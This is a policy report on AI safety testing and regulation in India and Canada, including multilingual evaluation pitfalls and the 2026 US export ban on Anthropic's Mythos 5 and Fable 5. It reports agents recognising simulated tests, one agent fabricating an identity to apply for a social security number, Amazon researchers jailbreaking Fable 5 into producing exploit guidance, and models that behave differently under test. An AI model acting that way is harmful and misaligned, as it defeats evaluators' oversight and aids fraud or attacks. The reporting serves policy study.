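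Automatic judging also got worse. One judge model disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat such exercises responsibly. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so unrealistic tools make all the results less reliable.

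These exercises made the institutes better at testing. In the third, they used two judges instead of one, kept the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' main sheet, and recorded more about the quality of each answer. Singapore AISI and a partner also ran a smaller follow-up, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which replaced some of the artificial set-ups with more realistic ones.

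### How a translated test can give a false result

One prompt in the second exercise, from a set of 100 about intellectual property, concerned T.S. Eliot's 1922 poem *The Waste Land* and tested whether a model would help someone break copyright. The Canadian institute translated the prompt into Cantonese and judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in the poem expired 50 years later, on 1 January 2016, so a Cantonese speaker in Toronto can copy it freely. A marker who follows the original purpose of the prompt will record a failure if a model helps the user and a success if it refuses. Both scores are wrong because the copying is legal, and even a flawless translation would not have corrected them. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the original marking would still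 be right.

A translated test can also make a model look safer than it is. In one French prompt, the testers told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a message in a simple cipher. The message was a question about the first crewed Moon landing, but the model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so it never reached the forbidden subject. Its answer counted as acceptable only because it had failed to understand the task, and a more capable version might decode the message correctly and fail the test.

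One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly measured how safely it answers in those two languages.

The judge itself can introduce errors. Vij and colleagues compared its verdicts on a request, made in English and Farsi, for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English ballad, whose hero had a Western name, but flagged the Farsi one, whose hero had an Afghan name, as endorsing illegal weapons.

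Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This is right but expensive, because it requires people who know the language, the local law and the danger in question. It also makes languages harder to compare, since a Cantonese test written from scratch differs from the English one. An institute therefore has to choose between ranking languages and finding out how a model treats the people who speak one of them. The second is usually more useful to a government, because it has to protect its citizens.

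### Research partnerships

Britain is Canada's main research partner. In July 2025 the two countries' institutes signed a C$1 million partnership on alignment. This became Canada's share of the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition that the UK institute leads. CIFAR announced the four winning projects in February 2026. The two governments also have a separate arrangement to exchange information on frontier capabilities, which they renewed in October.

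The sum is small. Four grants of C$165,000 come to C$660,000, so C$1 million would cover all four for a year but only two for the possible second year. Brooks reports that the researchers also get computing resources and expert support, which may be worth as much to them as the money. The partnership gives Canada a cheap way to connect its scientists with a larger programme, and Britain benefits from Canadian research without paying for all of it.

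Bei Jiang's project on rare failures would help with a weakness of the Network's own tests. If a model fails at a rate of p, the chance that it gives n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time, which is about 3/n for large n. The second exercise's full set had 100 prompts on violent crime, so a model that answered all of them safely could still fail on up to about 3% of similar requests. To show in this way that failures are rarer than one in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million safe answers in a row.

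Engineers face the same difficulty with bridges and power grids, which they cannot test by waiting for a collapse. They can deliberately make failures more common, for example by concentrating on the most dangerous conditions, and then correct for how unusual those conditions are. They can also study near misses and extrapolate. For Jiang, the hard part will be knowing how often real users of language models create the dangerous conditions, because a wrong assumption about that would make even a precise estimate wrong.

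India's nearest equivalent is a medical partnership. In September 2025 the Press Information Bureau (PIB) announced that IndiaAI and a national institute for digital health research would work with HealthAI, which runs a network of health regulators that also includes Britain and Singapore. The partners are to share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinics. This could protect many patients, and it gives Indian officials regular contact with two of the Network's most active members. But the partnership deals with medical products, while the Alignment Project funds research on controlling advanced models in general.

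### Bengio's report as diplomacy

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides support staff. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including India, Canada, China, the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the other experts have the final say over the text.

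Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. Bengio's report doesn't need this approval, so it can describe dangers more frankly. The drawback is that a minister can praise it without accepting any particular conclusion.

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It found that no single safeguard is reliable and that several layers of protection work better than one. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. The report also warned that pre-release tests increasingly fail to predict how a model will behave once deployed, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use. The Network's testers had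 encountered a simple form of this problem in their third exercise.

TIME reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, withheld its support from this one. That was a serious loss for a report about mostly American companies. The report had little visible effect on the diplomats in New Delhi. They had it a week before the draft of 10 February, which left out frontier risk. Its influence is more likely to come through officials and scientists who use it to write rules or design tests. It also saves governments with few specialists from reviewing thousands of papers themselves.

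Bengio also founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build safer AI rather than measure the dangers of existing systems. It started in June 2025 with about US$30 million, nearly as much as the Canadian institute's original five-year budget. The money came from private donors, including the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

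LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why, without pursuing goals of its own. A developer could use it to check an agent's actions in advance, estimating the probability of harm and blocking an action if the risk was too high. Bengio's Canadian grant supports closely related work.

The idea is attractive, but frontier developers would have to adopt it. A check that slows an agent or blocks useful work would put them at a disadvantage. Canada also has limited control over the project. It supplied the founder and the research community, but most of the original donors were foreign and could move their money elsewhere.

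### Have shared findings changed a model, a policy or a release?

The clearest influence so far is on advice to testers. In February 2026 the Network's members agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as one of eight points of consensus.

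In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for independent testers who use existing tests. Its advice includes checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary.

The guide took 20 months from the Network's launch and covers the easiest part of the subject. It leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, most problems specific to agents, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something compared with, for example, an internet search. A government worried about biological weapons needs uplift studies more than it needs another multiple-choice test. The Network plans to give agents particular attention next.

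Developers' own guidance is the best evidence that the Network's findings are being used. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It cites the Network's second exercise as evidence that jailbreak safeguards are weakest outside English and that automatic judges can make mistakes. It recommends validating these judges separately in each language, having native speakers carry out the attacks, and reporting results by language instead of as one average.

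The Forum also mentions the New Delhi commitment on languages, applying a concern that India had put on the agenda to the dangers that India's declaration left out. In one of its examples, an answer about biological materials may carry little risk in a country that controls access to them, and much more in a country that does not. Testers who work only in English, with Western laws in mind, could miss the difference. The Forum calls safety institutes "natural partners" for building tests in local languages, and India's institute could do this work without waiting to join the Network.

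These are changes in what experts recommend, which a developer can ignore without breaking a promise. Any effect on a model would be hard to trace, because Vij and colleagues do not disclose which scores belong to Mistral Large and which to Gemma 2, so an outsider cannot tell which company had more to fix. Both models were already public, as was Llama 3.1, so the first two exercises could not have delayed their release.

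The institutes could make the next exercise easier to learn from by naming the models, giving developers time to respond and then testing the next version of each model. They would have to keep some of the prompts secret. The second exercise's test sets are on a public website, so a developer could train a model to pass them. A higher score on those public prompts might show that the company had repaired its safeguards, or only that the model had been trained on the questions.

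## What rules do India and Canada set for models built abroad?

India and Canada have almost no binding rules for the companies that build frontier models. Most of their laws and guidance apply to people who misuse AI, or to platforms, banks and other businesses that already answer to a regulator. Canada failed to pass a general AI law, and its Parliament is now considering a narrower bill on social media and chatbots. India decided against a general law and relies on older statutes, although it tightened its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Neither country requires a developer such as OpenAI or Google to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

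### What twenty jurisdictions require

The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined the AI rules of twenty middle powers as they stood on 30 July 2026. They searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. Loss of human control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. In all, 101 documents qualified.

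The researchers then went through each document section by section and recorded the provisions in four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** duties to identify severe risks to a sector or to society.
- **Evaluation:** testing a model or system, or checking claims about it.
- **Prohibitions:** bans on particular uses, capabilities or results, and arrangements for noticing a breach.
- **Incident reporting:** duties to notify someone after serious harm has occurred.

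They recorded 382 provisions and 205 areas where a completed search found none. For each provision, they noted who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document had legal force. They kept wording and legal force separate because a strategy can use the word "must" without binding anyone. An AI model helped with most of the extraction, and a researcher checked every entry against the original text.

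Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, according to the paper's abstract (its conclusion gives the number as fifteen). But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and more than half of those are in the EU and Brazil. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are binding.

The abstract also states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The paper's detailed findings include one exception, Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. According to both the abstract and the findings, India and Canada have no such duty.

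These figures describe what the documents require, and practice can differ. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". By contrast, a Canadian expert said Canada's voluntary code for AI companies carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have stricter rules that they do not publish.

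### What the study found in India and Canada

| | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | One provision, limited to a single sector | General provisions, with no duty to send the results to an authority |
| Evaluation | Published methods that nobody has to apply | Government testing, with companies taking part by agreement |
| Prohibitions | Mostly "should" wording; three concern a model's capabilities | Too few for a useful comparison |
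| Incident reporting | Five provisions, none of them for model developers | None |
| Definitions | Three, the strongest of them in a strategy document | One, which covers only generative AI |
| Binding law | One provision | Some provisions, but fewer than South Korea's eight |

India looks like the more active regulator, with twenty provisions in nine documents and some coverage of all four areas. It has more provisions on incident reporting than any jurisdiction outside the EU. But they apply to public authorities, suppliers, online platforms and organisations that use AI, and do not name the company that trained the model.

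Canada has a safety institute that could receive incident reports, but no rule requires anyone to send them. Even an ordinary reporting duty would have done little to prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because such duties apply only after serious harm has occurred. A duty to report warning signs, such as the account that OpenAI had banned, would have been more useful. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty of that kind in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

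### The Canadian law that failed

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the act would have required risk assessments, measures against bias and public reporting for "high-impact" AI systems. It would also have given a minister power to issue orders and created new criminal offences for AI. The government left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

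David Lametti, now Canada's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the bill was "edging more towards the European model". OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the bill was introduced, which exposed a gap in its approach. The bill sorted systems by the stakes of their use, which suits a loan-approval tool better than a general-purpose model. The House of Commons approved the AI part in principle in April 2023 and sent the bill to its industry committee, according to openparliament.ca. Late that year, the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems.

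The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Critics had called it vague and said the government drafted it with little public consultation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames the bill's failure on a process that industry dominated and that excluded workers and civil society. The amended bill might have given Canada some power over models themselves, but how much would have depended on regulations that nobody had written.

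### What Canada proposes now

Canada's June 2026 strategy, AI for All, replaced the general law with three tracks: domestic capacity, laws against specific harms, and coalitions. The law firm Miller Thomson concludes that the government does not currently plan comprehensive AI legislation and is unlikely to revive the 2022 act.

On safety, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises new privacy and online-safety laws, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and the certification scheme for trustworthy products. The government also says it will "proactively work with frontier AI companies" to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national-security threats, but a company can decline without legal penalty. Like the safety institute, the strategy is based on the argument that trust leads to adoption. It notes that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust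 in AI.

That argument supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a poll in which 85% of Canadians wanted AI regulated, and it says Canada's minister went to the New Delhi summit without a functioning AI law. It also argues that the government could do much more with existing human-rights, consumer, competition and procurement law. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, by contrast welcomes the strategy as a step towards governing AI through the rule of law. But it adds that middle powers have "little control" over the most extreme risk, from artificial general intelligence.

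Six days after publishing the strategy, the Government of Canada said in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. The bill would temporarily ban social media accounts for children under 16. It would also regulate chatbots, and DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists duties to intervene when a user is in crisis and a ban on chatbots posing as humans. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law with penalties that Osman and Patriquin (2026) describe as very large in *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*.

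The bill would give Canada legal authority over foreign frontier developers, but only as operators of chatbots in Canada, not as builders of models. Its main chatbot duties protect the person using the chatbot, so they would probably do more for a suicidal teenager who uses one than for someone a user plans to attack.

Two specialists quoted in insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) want more from the bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of AI Governance and Safety Canada, said its effect would depend heavily on details still to come. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said the government would have to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users.

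A second bill, C-36, followed on 15 June and would replace Canada's privacy law for businesses. Companies would have to explain some automated decisions to the people affected, but the bill has no equivalent of the 2022 AI act. Penalties for some offences could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association welcomes the stronger enforcement but says broad exceptions for business weaken the bill. Neither bill had got beyond first reading when Parliament broke for the summer (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act* and *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026).

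### Why India has no general AI law

India's electronics ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, three months before the summit. The guidelines state that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing statutes already cover many of the risks and early regulation could hold back innovation. A person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent may breach the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023.

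The guidelines address frontier risks. They call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own. According to Schwab and colleagues, they also contain one of only four provisions in the sample on testing whether people can stop or override a system. The other three are from the Australian state of New South Wales. But the guidelines are a strategy document, so developers can ignore these passages without breaking the law.

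India also chose to keep penalties out of its planned national database of AI incidents. A committee of its central bank recommended the same for finance, proposing "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to report early. India is the only jurisdiction in the study that deliberately omits penalties. The reasoning is sound for an Indian bank, which deals with its regulator all the time and may hide a fault if admitting it brings a penalty. But a developer in California has no such relationship with the Indian government and loses nothing by not reporting.

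Another weakness of relying on older laws is that each covers only the problem its drafters had in mind. A rule on data breaches applies when data leaks, and a rule on fraud applies when someone loses money. Schwab and colleagues' analysis suggests that no duty may apply if a model deceives its operators during a test without causing a leak or a financial loss.

The main legal change in 2026 was an amendment to India's rules for online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, which the government issued on 10 February, six days before the New Delhi summit opened. The amendment shortens the deadlines for taking down material and requires platforms to report content to the authorities when it involves an offence that another law already makes reportable. A platform that fails to act can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection it has for what users post. This is India's only binding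 provision in the study, and the only binding requirement outside the EU for private companies to report serious AI incidents. Like Canada's C-34, it deals with harms that voters can already see.

### One cyberattack under two kinds of rule

Rules on how a model is used and rules on the model itself can address the same danger at different times. Suppose an American company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them. A criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital in Chennai.

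A rule on use takes effect when someone attacks. Indian police can charge the attacker if they can identify and reach that person, who may be in another country. The hospital reports the attack to CERT-In, India's computer-emergency agency. CERT-In's guidance now lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events covered by an existing duty to report within six hours. A quick report could help other hospitals fix the same flaw, but the Chennai hospital has already lost its systems and the model is still on sale.

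A rule on the model applies before release. The developer must test whether the model can carry out such attacks and reduce the risk before anyone can buy access. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and backs this with fines. If the developer fixes the model, both the hospital in Chennai and one in Halifax are safer.

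Rules on models are harder to write. Hospital security staff could use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a complete ban would hurt defenders too. Legislators would have to decide how much capability is too much, who measures it and who may still have access, and they would need a way to examine the model. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 concern uses, 24 concern capabilities and 13 concern harmful results. None sets a capability threshold, and none bans offensive cyber capability.

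Rules on use still apply when the developer is out of reach or has published the model for anyone to download, so a country needs them as well as rules on developers. India and Canada have concentrated on uses partly because their police, courts and regulators can already reach the people involved.

### Can a large market change the model itself?

After the European Union passed its data-protection law, the GDPR, many firms rebuilt their systems to European standards and used them for customers elsewhere too, because running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. Scholars call this influence on companies' behaviour abroad the Brussels effect.

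AI rules may not spread in the same way. Christoph, an analyst whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. European customers receive detailed risk assessments, and customers in other countries receive whatever their own law requires. Training the model is the expensive part, so a second set of documents costs very little. If this is right, a large market mostly gets better information about the same product.

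Iradukunda, of the Kenyan research group ILINA, argues the opposite about the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the code have reason to follow it worldwide. But the code binds only its signatories. Christoph also accepts that frontier models could be an exception if European rules require changes to the model early enough to influence its design.

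The two positions are closer than they look, because the answer depends on where a company can put the safeguard. A company could probably comply with Canada's proposed ban on chatbots posing as humans by adding an instruction or a filter for Canadian users, without changing the model or the chatbot for anyone else. Sycophancy is different because training helps to produce it, and a filter for flattery may not work well. If Canada required a real reduction in sycophancy, the company might have to retrain the model, which would also benefit users in India. But it would first compare the cost of retraining with what it earns in Canada.

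A developer could also delay a product or withdraw it from the country. This is a more credible threat against Canada than against the EU. India has far more potential users, but many pay little or nothing, so its market is worth less to a developer than its population suggests. Companies can also ask the US government for help. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about digital rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the main targets.

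Countries would have more influence if they made the same demands, but even the EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions that legislate for models, disagree about which ones to cover. South Korea's strictest class covers only state-of-the-art models that pose severe risks and were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore meet the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

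India and Canada could still do more with the powers they have. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to have a system tested before release and checked again after a major update. Either country could write the same conditions into its public contracts without passing an AI law. The conditions would bind only companies that want government business, but many frontier developers want it.

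They could also send evidence to a regulator with stronger powers. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Schwab and colleagues suggest that other countries record serious incidents using the EU code's categories of harm and share those records with the office. A failure documented in Hindi or Cree could then lead the office to issue an order. That order would directly protect only Europeans, but the company might fix the model everywhere if it decided that this was cheaper than maintaining two versions.

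## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to frontier models?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. When the ban ended, American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Canada's cyber agency had gained access to an earlier version ten days before the ban. India's government was still asking for access in July and had it by early October. No published US rule protects either country from another cutoff.

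### A model for invited defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore created Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports 12 named launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations. No Indian bank, technology company or government agency was among them.

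Within days, Indian firms asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. The digital payments companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India consulted regulators abroad. The bank relied on foreign counterparts who had closer access to Anthropic's operations, according to Tech Observer.

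On 23 April, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented" at a meeting with bank leaders. Three days later, the cyber agency CERT-In told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours. By late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) were checking sensitive financial and government software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). The government relies on both companies, as Infosys runs India's service-tax platform and TCS runs its passport system, according to Outlook Business.

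Canada was also outside the scheme at first. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met Anthropic in April and told The Logic that he was confident in the government's defences, citing the Canadian safety institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. But on 29 April the country's bank regulator warned banks and insurers that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to The Next Web's *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

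On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements, and that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Solomon confirmed the same day that Canada's government had joined through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He told BetaKit that the agency would use the model to test systems and protect government services and critical infrastructure.

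It is less clear whether India had access in June. The Financial Times listed it among the countries with newly admitted organisations, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. But a month later the Indian IT ministry said it was still negotiating to join. Either a few Indian organisations had been admitted but the government's own testers had not, or India was on the list but did not yet have working access.

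### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a government directive to suspend access to both for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

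Washington used export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States, and would face penalties for a breach, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Under US law, giving a foreigner controlled technology on American soil can count as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco as well as customers in Toronto. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

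The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business, and no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time. Its other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to an older one.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until US national-security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

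Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including several weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But other testers could easily check the claim, and if it is right, the ban on Fable 5 denied foreign attackers very little. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

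### Who kept access, and how it came back

| Model | Before 12 June | During the ban | From July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | Some kept it, including Cisco and Dragos | Unclear which partners still used it |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Suspended, then restored to over 100 US organisations after 26 June | US organisations first; the EU's cyber agency by September |
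| Fable 5 | The general public | Suspended for everyone | The general public again |

The directive did not name Mythos Preview, which may explain why two American companies kept access to it. Enisa, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing after the directive, according to Outlook Business. Canada's Cyber Centre had been using Mythos Preview, so it could have kept its access too, but it is unclear whether it did.

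The US government's own agencies also had trouble with access. Parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA, which protects civilian government networks, had received full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after Apple and Google, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

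On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

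Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. The company promised US agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for government tests and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from other tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. Such a scale might have prevented the June dispute, which was largely about whether one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product.

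Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both models, but *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Washington kept them on Mythos 5. Both accounts may describe the same situation, because Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over foreign partners after the licence requirement ended. The practical effect on a bank in Mumbai would have been the same under either account.

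OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 suggests that Washington can also limit access without a formal order. In late June, at the administration's request, the company offered a preview only to partners the US government had approved. It planned a wider release within weeks.

### Effects in India and Canada

India had more everyday users who could lose access. It accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, according to The Wire, and TCS had just formed a partnership with Anthropic to sell AI to large companies. Indian businesses began considering open models they could run on their own machines. Gupta quotes experts who doubt that these customers would return quickly, since they would have to test and certify their systems again.

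On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, asked American officials in Washington for protection against abrupt cutoffs. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that the officials gave assurances that trusted partners would have consistent access. But India still had no access to Mythos 5 in mid-July.

CERT-In meanwhile set up an isolated testing environment with other models, according to IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Gupta quotes Krishnan as saying that these substitutes were 60–70% as capable as Mythos, while Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports him as saying that existing models could carry out 60–70% of the testing. Neither account includes how the figure was measured, so it is best read as meaning that the substitutes were useful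 but clearly worse than Mythos.

The government also asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, how to make India's AI more self-reliant, according to Free Press Journal. By early October, CERT-In had access to Mythos, nearly half a year after India first asked. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency was using limited data in an isolated environment to avoid exposing sensitive information. This is prudent because a list of flaws in a national payment system would be valuable to thieves.

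Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned about dependence, saying that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that Carney, who was on his way to a G7 summit, had already spent 45 minutes discussing AI with France's president. His mild tone is understandable, since Canada was also negotiating over its trade agreement with the United States that week. Carney has elsewhere compared reliance on a few frontier models with the concentration of risk before the 2008 financial crisis.

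Canadian technology firms lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* reports that many in the sector concluded that middle powers need both guaranteed access to foreign models and less reliance on them. The Next Web could not establish whether any Canadian bank has had access to Mythos. The Royal Bank of Canada's head of AI said in June that the bank was building its own AI defences.

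Canada may also gain access through its alliances. In November OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity model, and NATO staff built AI agents with the company's help during an exercise, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). Canada, unlike India, is a NATO member, but NATO's use of a model in an exercise does not automatically protect Canadian hospitals.

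### Why access matters for safety

Safety institutes cannot test models they are not allowed to use. ThePrint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take professionals about 20 hours. The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. British officials could therefore judge Anthropic's warnings for themselves, while the Reserve Bank of India depended on what other regulators told it.

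When Microsoft repairs a flaw in its software, Indian banks benefit like any other customer that installs the update. But Glasswing's first partners had little reason to examine software that only India uses, such as its tax platform. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Delhi think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a frontier model could combine several modest flaws across India's connected identity and financial systems. One of these systems, the Unified Payments Interface, handles over 18 billion transactions a month.

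A fix published by others can even create danger for a while, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. ThePrint cites a Cloud Security Alliance estimate that the average time from disclosure to a confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. Indian public-sector banks take longer than that to install patches.

A weaker model helps but can give false comfort. Suppose Mythos could find 100 flaws in a payment system and CERT-In's substitute could find 65. Fixing those 65 is worthwhile, but the bank would not know about the other 35, which an attacker with a stronger model would use.

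Access is also of limited use without enough skilled staff. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and fixing them the new bottleneck. An agency that can check only fifty of the thousand reports it receives gains much less from access than the announcement implies.

### Security or discrimination?

The US government had good reasons to keep Mythos 5 restricted. Every new user gives the model another way to leak, and unauthorised people had reportedly got into Mythos Preview through an outside vendor on the day it was announced. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so defenders had only a short head start, and it is a government's job to protect its own power grids first during that time.

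The allies object to how Washington decided who would lose access. The order treated Canada, a military and intelligence ally, the same as China. India had joined Pax Silica four months earlier, but membership did not exempt it from the order. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) describes the order as a new source of division between the United States and its partners. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, told Gupta that case-by-case permission could turn access into a bargaining tool.

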